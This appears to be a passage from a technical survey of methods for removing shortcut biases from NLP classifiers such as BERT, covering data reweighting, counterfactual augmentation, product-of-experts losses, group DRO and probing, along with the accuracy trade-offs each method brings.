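Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from language models. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that reweighting the data to balance single words leaves much of the bias in place. The strongest evidence comes from QQP, where reweighting removed two thirds of the imbalance but every model still showed strong bias. SNLI is weaker evidence because 70% of the average imbalance remained for the models to learn. They didn't try balancing bigrams along with single words.

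The networks in these experiments date from 2019 or earlier, and the largest is RoBERTa-large. Current language models usually see most of their pretraining text only about once. By Byrd and Lipton's reasoning, example weights should keep more of their effect in that kind of training, but these experiments did not test that.

### Removing and repeating examples

Weights of 0 and 1 amount to filtering. To balance "nobody" this way, a developer would keep the 13 unusual examples and six or seven contradictions, and delete the other 2,361 or so contradictions. That leaves about 20 examples, somewhat fewer than the effective sample size of 29 from reweighting. But Byrd and Lipton found that deleting part of a class had a lasting effect on a network's predictions, while weighting the loss to the same degree did not. They suggest deletion as a possible alternative to weighting when the training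 set is large enough.

A developer can also filter a dataset without first identifying the shortcut. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AFLite, a procedure that repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and deletes the examples they predict most easily. AFLite removed one SNLI example with the premise "The dog is catching a treat" and the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat", which contains two familiar signs of contradiction, "cat" and "not". The examples it kept had less word overlap between the sentences, but many more of them were neutral than contradictions, so filtering had replaced some clues in the text with an imbalance in the labels.

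Repeating the unusual examples also reweights the data, with whole numbers as weights. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, repeated MNLI training examples whose hypothesis contains a word that signals contradiction, such as "not", "never" or "anything", but whose label is not contradiction. Separately, they created synthetic examples by adding meaningless phrases such as "and false is not true" to existing hypotheses.

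They tested an LSTM on hard cases, meaning examples that contain a contradiction word but are not contradictions. Some came from MNLI and others from a "stress test" made with the same kind of meaningless phrase as the synthetic training examples.

| Examples added | All of MNLI (%) | Hard cases from MNLI (%) | Hard cases from the stress test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 45.7 | 38.7 |
| 500 repeated | 69.7 | 46.3 | 40.2 |
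| 20,000 repeated | 69.2 | 49.0 | 40.2 |
| 50,000 repeated | 69.1 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| 500 synthetic | 69.8 | 45.7 | 65.8 |
| 20,000 synthetic | 70.0 | 45.9 | 68.3 |
| 50,000 synthetic | 69.7 | 47.1 | 68.4 |

Repetition helped a little, but the best result was only 3.3 points above the baseline, which varied by about 2.3 points (one standard deviation) between runs. Increasing the repetitions from 20,000 to 50,000 gave no further gain on the MNLI cases. Training on just 500 synthetic examples raised the stress-test score by 27 points but didn't help on real sentences. The model had learned to disregard the phrase "and false is not true", and a developer who checked only the stress test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

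Zhou and Bansal did better by changing the model. Alongside the main network, they trained a second one that received the words without their order. During training, they removed from the combined output whatever the second network's output could account for, so the main network had to learn more than which words were present. Accuracy on the hard cases from MNLI rose to 56.3%, and overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. This supports Serrano and colleagues' view that methods should also target the model. However, Zhou and Bansal used an LSTM that encodes each sentence separately and did not try their method on a transformer.

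### Rewriting examples to change the label

People can also write new examples, which add variety that repeating old ones does not. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit existing examples just enough to change the label. For example, one worker kept the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" but changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Whatever the worker leaves unchanged now occurs with both labels, so it can no longer predict either one.

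For SNLI, workers revised the premise and the hypothesis separately, towards each of the two other labels. About 1,670 original pairs became 8,300. Each original hypothesis now appeared with three premises and three different labels, so the hypothesis alone said nothing about which label was right. An LSTM that saw only hypotheses scored 44.0% on ordinary SNLI examples after training on this set, down from 60.2% after training on 8,300 unedited pairs. Kaushik and colleagues then trained BERT on complete pairs:

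| Training data | Original test pairs (%) | Revised premises (%) | Revised hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 pairs, including revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the revisions raised the score on revised premises by 20 points and lowered it on the original test by about 4. The revisions also helped more on revised premises than 60 times as many ordinary examples did. After workers reversed the sentiment of film reviews, words such as "horror" and "romantic" no longer predicted the label. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on a mix of 3,400 original and revised film reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original ones.

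The gains for natural language inference are less convincing, because the revised test pairs came from the same editing process as the revised training pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used MNLI as an independent test. RoBERTa-base did no better on MNLI after training on the 8,300 original and revised pairs than on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. It did better than after training on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits had some value as extra data. But small edits reuse most of the original wording, and the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

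Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can do harm. If workers always turn entailments into contradictions by changing the verb, as in "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking", the word "two" occurs equally often with both labels, so it looks as irrelevant as a shortcut would. A model trained on these pairs can learn to compare only verbs and miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three". In a linear version of this problem, Joshi and He prove that such partial editing gives a worse model than no editing if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total strength of the legitimate ones.

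RoBERTa showed the same pattern with training sets of 1,400 examples. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on other insertions and 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. After training on ordinary SNLI pairs, it scored 74.9% and 69.3%. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI. With the full edited data, BERT scored about the same on MNLI as with ordinary pairs (60.2% against 59.7%), while RoBERTa did worse (70.0% against 73.8%).

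The edits also strengthened a shortcut they were supposed to remove. Inserting "no" or "not" easily turns an entailment into a contradiction, and "no" is among the words that Kaushik and colleagues' workers most often inserted for that purpose. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original SNLI pairs. Accuracy on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs, but 55.7% after training on edited ones.

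## Changing the training loss to discourage a shortcut

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and change the loss so that the network learns less from examples it can solve with a shortcut. Most methods of this kind use a bias-only model, a weak classifier that is given only the shortcut features. If this model confidently predicts an example's correct label, the new loss gives that example less weight.

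Building a bias-only model takes some knowledge of the shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) builds one for word overlap from features that measure how many words two sentences share. For questions about images, its bias-only model is given only the type of question, because "tennis" was the most common training answer to questions beginning "What sport" and a model could predict it without the image. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) tests three bias-only models: a BERT given only the hypothesis, a classifier that ignores word order, and one with hand-picked features such as overlap and negation. It keeps these features in the main model's input because a word like "not" is part of a sentence's meaning, and only the word's relation to the label needs correcting.

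### Product of experts

The simplest of these losses multiplies the two models' probabilities. If the main model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the bias-only model gives it $b_k$, the combined probability is

$$\hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}$$

Training computes the cross-entropy on $\hat p$ but updates only the main model. At test time, the developer uses the main model without the bias-only model.

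Suppose the main model gives each of three labels a probability of one third, while the bias-only model gives 0.9 to one label and 0.05 to each of the others.

| | Ordinary training | Bias-only model favours the correct label | Bias-only model favours a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined probability of the correct label | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Loss | 1.099 | 0.105 | 2.996 |
| Gradient on the correct label's score (size) | 0.667 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

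An example that breaks the shortcut therefore pushes the main model 9.5 times as hard as one that follows it. Suppose 90% of the examples with a certain word are contradictions, and the bias-only model has learned this rate. Out of every ten such examples, nine each push the main model's score for "contradiction" up by 0.1, and one pushes it down by 0.9. These pushes cancel, so the word alone no longer moves the main model towards any label. To lower the loss further, the main model has to use something else in the sentences that distinguishes the one example from the other nine.

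Clark and colleagues compared this with weighting each example by $1-b_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. In the same case, the nine contradictions would have a total weight of 0.9 and the tenth example 0.95, so contradictions would keep 49% of the weight, more than the one-third they should have. Weighting worked especially badly when they planted a token that usually ruled out one label but didn't indicate which of the other two was correct. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so almost all of them got the same weight.

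He and colleagues reached the same formula by another route, which they call DRiFt, for debiasing by residual fitting. They train the biased classifier first, then train the main model so that the sum of the two models' scores predicts the label. The main model thus fits the residual, the part of the answer that the biased classifier leaves unexplained. Softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities, so this is product of experts again. Their analysis splits the loss into three parts:

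$$-\log\hat p_y=-\log p_y+\log\sum_k b_k\,p_k-\log b_y$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the last does not depend on the main model. The middle term penalizes agreement with the biased classifier. In the example above, the sum inside it is 0.333 when the main model gives every label equal probability and 0.815 when it copies the biased classifier's probabilities. Training proceeds as usual when the biased classifier gives every label equal probability, but if it gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from that example.

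The penalty can also discourage the use of legitimate evidence. In work by He and colleagues, a classifier that ignored word order labeled 81.2% of SNLI's test examples correctly, and they acknowledge that some of this success came from the meanings of the words. Product of experts discourages the main model from learning anything the bias-only model has learned, whether or not it is a shortcut.

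### Learned-mixin

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only under an assumption. Let $x^b$ be the shortcut features and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the example. If the two are independent once the label $c$ is known, then

$$p(c\mid x)\ \propto\ p(c\mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c\mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

The bias-only model supplies $p(c\mid x^b)$, which leaves the main model to supply $p(c\mid x^{-b})$, the prediction without the shortcut. (When the labels are equally common, $p(c)$ makes no difference.)

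Clark and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They put a token at the start of each MNLI hypothesis and a marker at the end. In 80% of the examples, the marker was "0" and the token indicated the correct label 90% of the time. In the rest, the marker was "1" and the token was random. The bias-only model received only the token, so it relied on it equally in both cases. The main model also received the marker, and when the marker was "1" it learned to offset the bias-only model's errors by lowering the probability of the label the token indicated. This left the main model biased against that label once the bias-only model was removed. It gave the label an average probability of 22.5% when the marker was "1", while an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

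Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big)$$

The main model computes a non-negative value $g(x)$ from its last hidden layer. In the same experiment, $g$ was about 1.91 when the marker was "0" and zero when it was "1". The average probability also rose to 34.5%, close to the unbiased value.

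This freedom lets the main model set $g$ to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, which Clark and colleagues saw happen on some datasets. They therefore added a penalty on the entropy (the spread) of $\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$. For bias-only probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.10 if $g=0$ and 0.39 if $g=1$, so the penalty favours keeping the bias-only model in use.

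### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, object that product of experts leaves the main model little to learn from the examples the shortcut solves, which in effect shrinks the training set. Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps these examples but asks for less confidence on them. They first train a teacher, a model of the same design as the main one, with the ordinary loss. They then soften the teacher's probabilities $\hat t_{i,j}$ for example $i$:

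$$S_{i,j}=\frac{\hat t_{i,j}^{\,1-\beta_i}}{\sum_k \hat t_{i,k}^{\,1-\beta_i}}$$

The bias weight $\beta_i$ is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The main model is then trained to reproduce the softened probabilities.

| | Correct label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Softened with a bias weight of 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
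| Softened with a bias weight of 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

For an undecided main model, the target of 0.41 gives a push of only about 0.07, weaker than the 0.1 under product of experts. Training leads to different results under the two methods because here the main model has to rank the correct label first by itself, whereas in product of experts the bias-only model already does so.

Softening also removes most of the information a word gives the model about the label. If 90% of a word's examples are contradictions with a target of 0.41, and the teacher gets the other 10% right, the average target for "contradiction" is about 0.37, close to one third.

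The method needs enough examples that the shortcut does not solve. In QQP, the biased model got almost 80% of the training examples right, and it gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets for QQP were therefore nearly uniform and gave the main model little to learn from. On HANS, some of the gain had nothing to do with the shortcut, since training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities produced about 40% of it.

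### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Other methods need no description of the shortcut. They detect it with a deliberately weak model, assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a weak model with the ordinary loss, freezes it, and combines it with the main model by product of experts. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) uses a detector of the same design as the main model, but trains it so little that it learns only shallow patterns. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) combines models of different capacities. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) builds the detector from the main model's shallow layers and trains both together.

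A weak model learns whatever is easy, legitimate or not. In the film-review example, "superb" might be as easy to learn as "Gazette". A weak model can also miss the shortcut that matters. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tried two weak models as shortcut detectors on MNLI: a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 examples, and a tiny BERT with two layers. Debiasing with either one helped on HANS but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on entailments that contain a negation word. Debiasing with a bias-only model that saw just the hypothesis, where the negation clue is, raised accuracy on those entailments slightly.

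*Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021) trains one model in the ordinary way, with regularisation (limits that stop it from fitting the training data too closely), and notes which training examples it gets wrong. Without regularisation, a large network could fit every training example and leave no errors to find. JTT then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, without combining the two models' probabilities. If the first model relies on "nobody", its errors should include many of the 13 SNLI examples in which the word is misleading. They will also include mislabelled examples, which will get extra weight too.

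If the shortcut is known, a developer can divide the examples into groups by label and shortcut, for instance contradictions with "nobody" and other examples with "nobody". Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large networks, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

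$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $n_g$ is the size of group $g$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. If the average loss is 0.05 on the 2,368 contradictions and 2 on the 13 other examples, the overall average is only 0.06, but group DRO tries to reduce the higher group average, which is 2.

Sagawa and Hashimoto found that this method fails in large networks unless it is combined with stronger penalties on large parameters or with early stopping. Such networks can fit all their training data, which brings every group's training loss close to zero even if the network does badly on new examples from the small groups. This resembles Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of example weights fades.

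An option that needs less compute is to keep the network and replace only its last layer, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into a prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that this is enough because an ordinary network has often learned the legitimate features as well as the shortcut, and only combines them badly. A new last layer, trained on data in which the shortcut does not predict the label, can combine them better. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) uses a related method that trains the features on one part of the training data and the last layer on another. This avoids training the last layer on examples that the features have already been fitted to.

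### Choosing settings without out-of-distribution data

Most of these methods have settings that control how strongly they discourage the shortcut. In-distribution accuracy is a poor measure for choosing these settings because using the shortcut raises it, so it tends to favour weak debiasing. A developer with no out-of-distribution data may still have no better measure.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Main settings |
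|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, DRiFt | Shortcut features | Design of the bias-only model |
| Learned-mixin | Shortcut features | Weight of the entropy penalty |
| Confidence regularisation | Shortcut features | Design of the bias-only model |
| Weak-model detectors | Nothing about the shortcut | How weak to make the detector |
| JTT | Sometimes group labels for a small validation set | Regularisation of the first model, extra weight on its errors |
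| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | Regularisation or stopping time |
| Nguyen's last-layer retraining | Group labels for training or validation data | Share of data used for the last layer |

Clark and colleagues chose the weight of their entropy penalty on the test set, which they call an important caveat. They would have preferred a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one. Utama and colleagues had the same problem when they compared their method, confidence regularisation, with learned-mixin, and they used the default weight. Confidence regularisation has no such weight, which is an advantage. But they picked the bias-only model's features to suit each challenge set, so they still used knowledge of the test that a developer might not have.

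*Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a model on a small set of group labels, uses it to predict the rest, and then applies group DRO. This reduces labelling, but someone still has to know what the groups are. Detectors that don't need this knowledge can be fragile. For example, Meissner and colleagues could not get adequate results on QQP with a detector trained on 500 examples.

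### Whether the shortcut is gone from inside the model

A better score on a challenge set shows that a model's predictions have changed. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether the shortcut had also disappeared from the model's internal representations. They trained BERT-base on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, with and without debiasing, and then froze each model. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to detect whether the input contained a shortcut feature from only the vector the model uses to make its prediction. The features were a negation word in the hypothesis, a hypothesis made up only of words from the premise, and a hypothesis whose words also appear in the premise in the same order (a subsequence). Half of the probe's examples had the feature.

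They measured how easily the probe could extract the feature by compression:

$$\mathcal C=\frac{L_{\text{unif}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

$L_{\text{unif}}$ is the number of bits needed to transmit the yes-or-no answers without looking at the vectors, and $L_{\text{online}}$ is the number needed with a probe that learns as the answers are sent. If 1,000 answers take 250 bits instead of 1,000, the compression is 4. A probe that becomes accurate after few examples gives higher compression than one that needs many, even if both end up equally accurate.

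The debiasing methods included several versions of product of experts, confidence regularisation, and debiased focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by $(1-b_y)^\gamma$. Clark and colleagues used this weighting with $\gamma=1$ for comparison. A larger $\gamma$ debiases more strongly. The table gives the results for one version of each method on MNLI, and its accuracy on the HANS examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

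| BERT-base | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1.4 | | 1.4 | |
| Before task training | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

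Ordinary training made the shortcut features easier to extract, and debiasing made them even easier to extract. All eight debiased versions had higher compression than the ordinary model on both features. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 also raised compression, which suggests that debiasing caused the increase. Nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, became only slightly easier to extract on average after debiasing, so the effect was mostly specific to the shortcuts.

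The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On FEVER, compression rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of the focal loss lowered compression for word overlap while still improving the HANS score. Mendelson and Belinkov also report that more robust models had more extractable shortcuts in six of seven comparisons, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. Each comparison covered only six to eight models, so none of these correlations is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level.

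Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that unbiased predictions do not imply unbiased representations, but add that this need not be a fault. A model may have to recognise a shortcut to discount it. In the HANS pair about the doctors and the lawyer, for example, it helps to detect that both sentences have the same words and then check their order. However, debiasing may have changed only how the model uses the feature, in which case further training on biased data could quickly restore the shortcut.

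The probe measures what information a vector contains, not how the model uses it, so it cannot show which interpretation is correct. Removing the feature from the vector and seeing how the predictions change would be more informative, for the same reason that erasure is more informative than an attention map.

### Later variants

Meissner and colleagues use masks to debias a BERT model already trained on the task. They freeze the model's parameters, learn a score for each one using a debiasing loss, and set those with scores below a threshold to zero. A developer can switch the mask off to recover the original model, or keep several masks for different shortcuts. Pruning with the ordinary loss did not have the same debiasing effect.

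The masks removed more from the attention modules than from the other parts of each layer, and more from early layers than from late ones. Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention heads may play an important part in encoding shortcuts. But they also note that late layers are more specific to the task, so the masks may remove more from early layers because this does less damage. A similar explanation could apply to the attention modules.

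He, Deng and colleagues (2023) change the training labels in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*. They first train a teacher model. If its confidence on an example exceeds 0.9, they treat this as a sign of a shortcut and move part of the label to an extra dummy class. For instance, the label (0, 1, 0) might become (0, 0.7, 0, 0.3). They use ordinary labels for the first two passes through the data and ignore the dummy class at test time.

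High confidence is weak evidence of a shortcut. In the paper's own measurements, the teacher was this confident on over 90% of in-distribution examples, but also on about 80% of challenge-set examples. The dummy class also leaves the ratio between the real labels' probabilities unchanged, since the correct label still gets 0.7 and the others get 0. Confidence regularisation, by contrast, brings those probabilities closer together.

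Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, soften a teacher's probabilities more on examples with many shortcut words. They identify these words by comparing the model's attention with a simulation of human reading, on the assumption that a shortcut word gets much attention from the model and little from a reader. The method depends on last-layer attention showing which words the model uses, which the erasure experiments put in doubt. Ren and Xiong did check the words they identified by masking them in the training data, and this improved BERT's challenge-set scores more than masking words chosen by label counts did.

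The divergence-based regularisation that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 also depends on an explanation. They train BERT normally and use Integrated Gradients to find the three tokens in each example that contribute most to the correct label. They then train a second BERT on the original text and on a copy in which those tokens may be masked, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_{\text{masked}},\,p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

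The first term of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The second penalises any difference between the model's predictions with and without the three tokens, so the model learns to answer the same way without them. Since those tokens may be real evidence, such as "excellent" in a film review, Li and colleagues mask them more often in examples where a bias-only model can confidently predict the label from the tokens alone.

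That bias-only model was 97% accurate on MNLI after training on 2,000 examples, which is suspiciously high for a model given only three tokens. It received BERT's vectors for the tokens, which can carry information from the whole text, and its test examples came from the data on which BERT had trained. Its predictions may therefore have reflected how well BERT had learned each example more than how strong the shortcut was. The method also depends on accurate attributions, and Integrated Gradients missed many of the planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT.

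Some of this work describes the models it studies as large language models, but the experiments used BERT and RoBERTa. Li and colleagues designed their method for models that developers fine-tune on one task, and leave prompted models such as Llama 2 and Mistral to future work. Someone who only prompts a model has no training loss to change. If a developer fine-tunes a larger model to choose among fixed labels, the formulas apply unchanged, but a detector weak enough to isolate shortcuts in BERT may not suit a model that can already do much of the task before fine-tuning.

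## What removing a shortcut costs in accuracy

A shortcut works on ordinary test data, so a model that stops using it often does worse on that data. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the model is ignoring a useful clue. The rest comes from side effects of the debiasing method, which a better method could avoid.

### Why to expect some loss

Suppose a task has two equally common classes. A shortcut indicates the right class 90% of the time, the proper cue does so 85% of the time, and for a given label their errors are independent. The shortcut is right and the proper cue wrong on 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of examples, and the reverse is true on 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%. The best model therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy is 90%. Without the shortcut, the best model's accuracy is 85%. No training method can recover those five points without using the shortcut.

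| How often the shortcut is right in the test data | Model that follows the shortcut (%) | Shortcut-free model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 85 |
| 85% | 85 | 85 |
| 50% | 50 | 85 |

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on where the model will run. If debiasing loses $a$ points on ordinary data and gains $b$ points on data where the shortcut fails, it raises overall accuracy when data of the second kind make up more than a share

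$$q=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

of the inputs. Here $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 35, so debiasing pays if more than 12.5% of the inputs come from a place where the shortcut is right only half the time.

Removing the shortcut would not lower accuracy if the proper cue were right 92% of the time, because the best model would already follow that cue. But a shortcut that is less accurate overall than the proper cue can still help on hard examples. Suppose the proper cue is always right on half of the examples and right 70% of the time on the other half, and the model can tell the halves apart. The cue alone gives 85% accuracy. Adding a shortcut that is right 80% of the time on each half raises this to 90%, because the best model uses the shortcut on the harder half.

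### Costs that come from the method

The crudest way to remove a shortcut is to delete every training example that a bias-only model gets right. He et al. (2019) compared this method with DRiFt, their version of product of experts. In their comparison, an ordinary BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI.

| What the bias-only model used | DRiFt, MNLI (%) | Deletion, MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis alone | 84.3 | 65.5 |
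| Words without their order | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| Hand-picked features such as overlap | 81.7 | 51.7 |

Deletion shrinks the training set and also reverses the shortcut. In the two-class example, it would leave only the 10% of examples where the shortcut is wrong. A model trained on those would learn to predict the opposite of what the shortcut indicates, and would score 10% on ordinary data. Something similar seems to have happened to BERT. After deletion based on the hand-picked features, its F1 scores on HANS were at most 10 for entailment and 66 to 67 for non-entailment, about what a model would get by never answering "entailment". Ordinary training had produced nearly the opposite pattern.

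Deleting examples worked much better when He and colleagues inserted a token and removed exactly the examples in which it revealed the label. Accuracy then fell only when the token was so common that few examples remained.

A method can also remove useful information along with the shortcut. With a bias-only model that ignored word order, DRiFt lowered accuracy on MNLI by 2.4 points for BERT and by 15.9 points for an older model that compares words without using their order. The bias-only model had already captured most of what the older model could learn.

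### What the losses cost BERT-base

Utama and colleagues compared three loss-based methods over five training runs each. The bias-only model took as input only the hypothesis for MNLI and only the claim for FEVER.

| Method | MNLI (%) | MNLI-hard (%) | FEVER (%) | Fever-Symmetric, versions 1 and 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 57.9 and 64.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 60.4 and 64.9 |
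| Product of experts | 83.5 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 61.7 and 65.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6 | 78.3 | 86.4 | 60.5 and 66.2 |

Confidence regularisation did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary data, but it improved accuracy on MNLI-hard only half as much as product of experts did. Learned-mixin lost more accuracy on MNLI than product of experts did and gained less on MNLI-hard.

Accuracy changed more unevenly than the overall scores suggest. Product of experts gained 3.0 points on MNLI-hard, which makes up a little under half of MNLI's test set, while its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 84.6% to 82.8%. Its accuracy on the other examples must therefore have fallen by about six points.

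Using product of experts to remove the word-overlap shortcut raised the HANS score from 61.1% to 69.2% and lowered MNLI test accuracy by 1.6 points. Utama and colleagues traced most of that loss to examples the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the lost accuracy, but the HANS score fell to its original level. The lost accuracy may have come from the shortcut itself, or the main model may never have learned the real evidence in those examples. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the loss, since confidence regularisation reached 69.1% on HANS with no loss on MNLI.

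All three methods lost accuracy on QQP, where word overlap solves most of the training examples.

| Method | QQP duplicates (%) | QQP non-duplicates (%) | PAWS duplicates (%) | PAWS non-duplicates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

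Product of experts raised accuracy on the PAWS non-duplicates by 40 points, but much of this gain came from the model answering "duplicate" less often, which lowered accuracy on the duplicates by 26 points. The average accuracy of the two classes, on which guessing scores 50%, rose only from 53.4% to 60.5%. Most PAWS pairs are non-duplicates, so a single overall score would make the improvement look much larger.

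Adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data improved accuracy on PAWS more than the three losses alone did. Ordinary BERT then scored 71.6% on the remaining PAWS pairs, and BERT with confidence regularisation scored 77.1%. Collecting such examples requires knowing the shortcut, as does using any of the three losses.

### When the legitimate features are sufficient

In the two-class example, the shortcut helps because the proper cue is imperfect. But Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a shortcut from a linear model can lower accuracy even when the legitimate features determine the answer exactly. They studied models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

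In one of their examples, the target is $y=2z_1+2z_2+2z_3$ and the shortcut is $s=z_1+2z_2-2z_3$. The only training example has $z=(1,0,0)$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without the shortcut, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and the other features 0, since the data contain no information about them. With the shortcut, it can split the weight between $z_1$ and $s$, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

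$$\hat y=z_1+s=2z_1+2z_2-2z_3$$

The shortcut happens to give $z_2$ the right weight but gives $z_3$ a badly wrong one. Removing the shortcut therefore raises the error for groups that differ mainly in $z_2$ and lowers it for groups that differ mainly in $z_3$.

The general result has the same form. Let $\theta$ be the true weights, $\beta$ the weights that define the shortcut, and $\Pi$ the projection onto the directions in which the training examples vary. The model without the shortcut has weights $\Pi\theta$, while the model with it behaves as if its weights were

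$$\Pi\theta+w(I-\Pi)\beta,\qquad w=\frac{\beta^\top\Pi\theta}{1+\beta^\top\Pi\beta}$$

The shortcut thus determines how the model behaves in directions that the training data do not constrain, and it helps a group if that behavior happens to be accurate for them. Khani and Liang also prove that removing the shortcut can raise the error even when the shortcut and the label are unrelated in both the training and the test data.

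They then trained small neural networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise lipstick. The shortcut was a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs (%) | Accuracy with the shortcut (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
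| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |

The one-point overall loss thus combines a 26-point gain for one group with an 11-point loss for another. In a second experiment, Khani and Liang hid 17 identity terms from a toxic-comment classifier. Overall accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For comments containing the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments and fell by 40 points on toxic ones.

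These were mild forms of removal, since the earrings were still visible in the photographs. The training sets were also very small. In an experiment on pairs of handwritten digits, the loss in accuracy shrank as the training data grew. Unlabelled data also helped. Khani and Liang used the lipstick model with the shortcut to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a shortcut-free model on both sets. This model scored 83.2%, recovering most of the lost percentage point, and kept nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings.

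### Reporting the trade-off fairly

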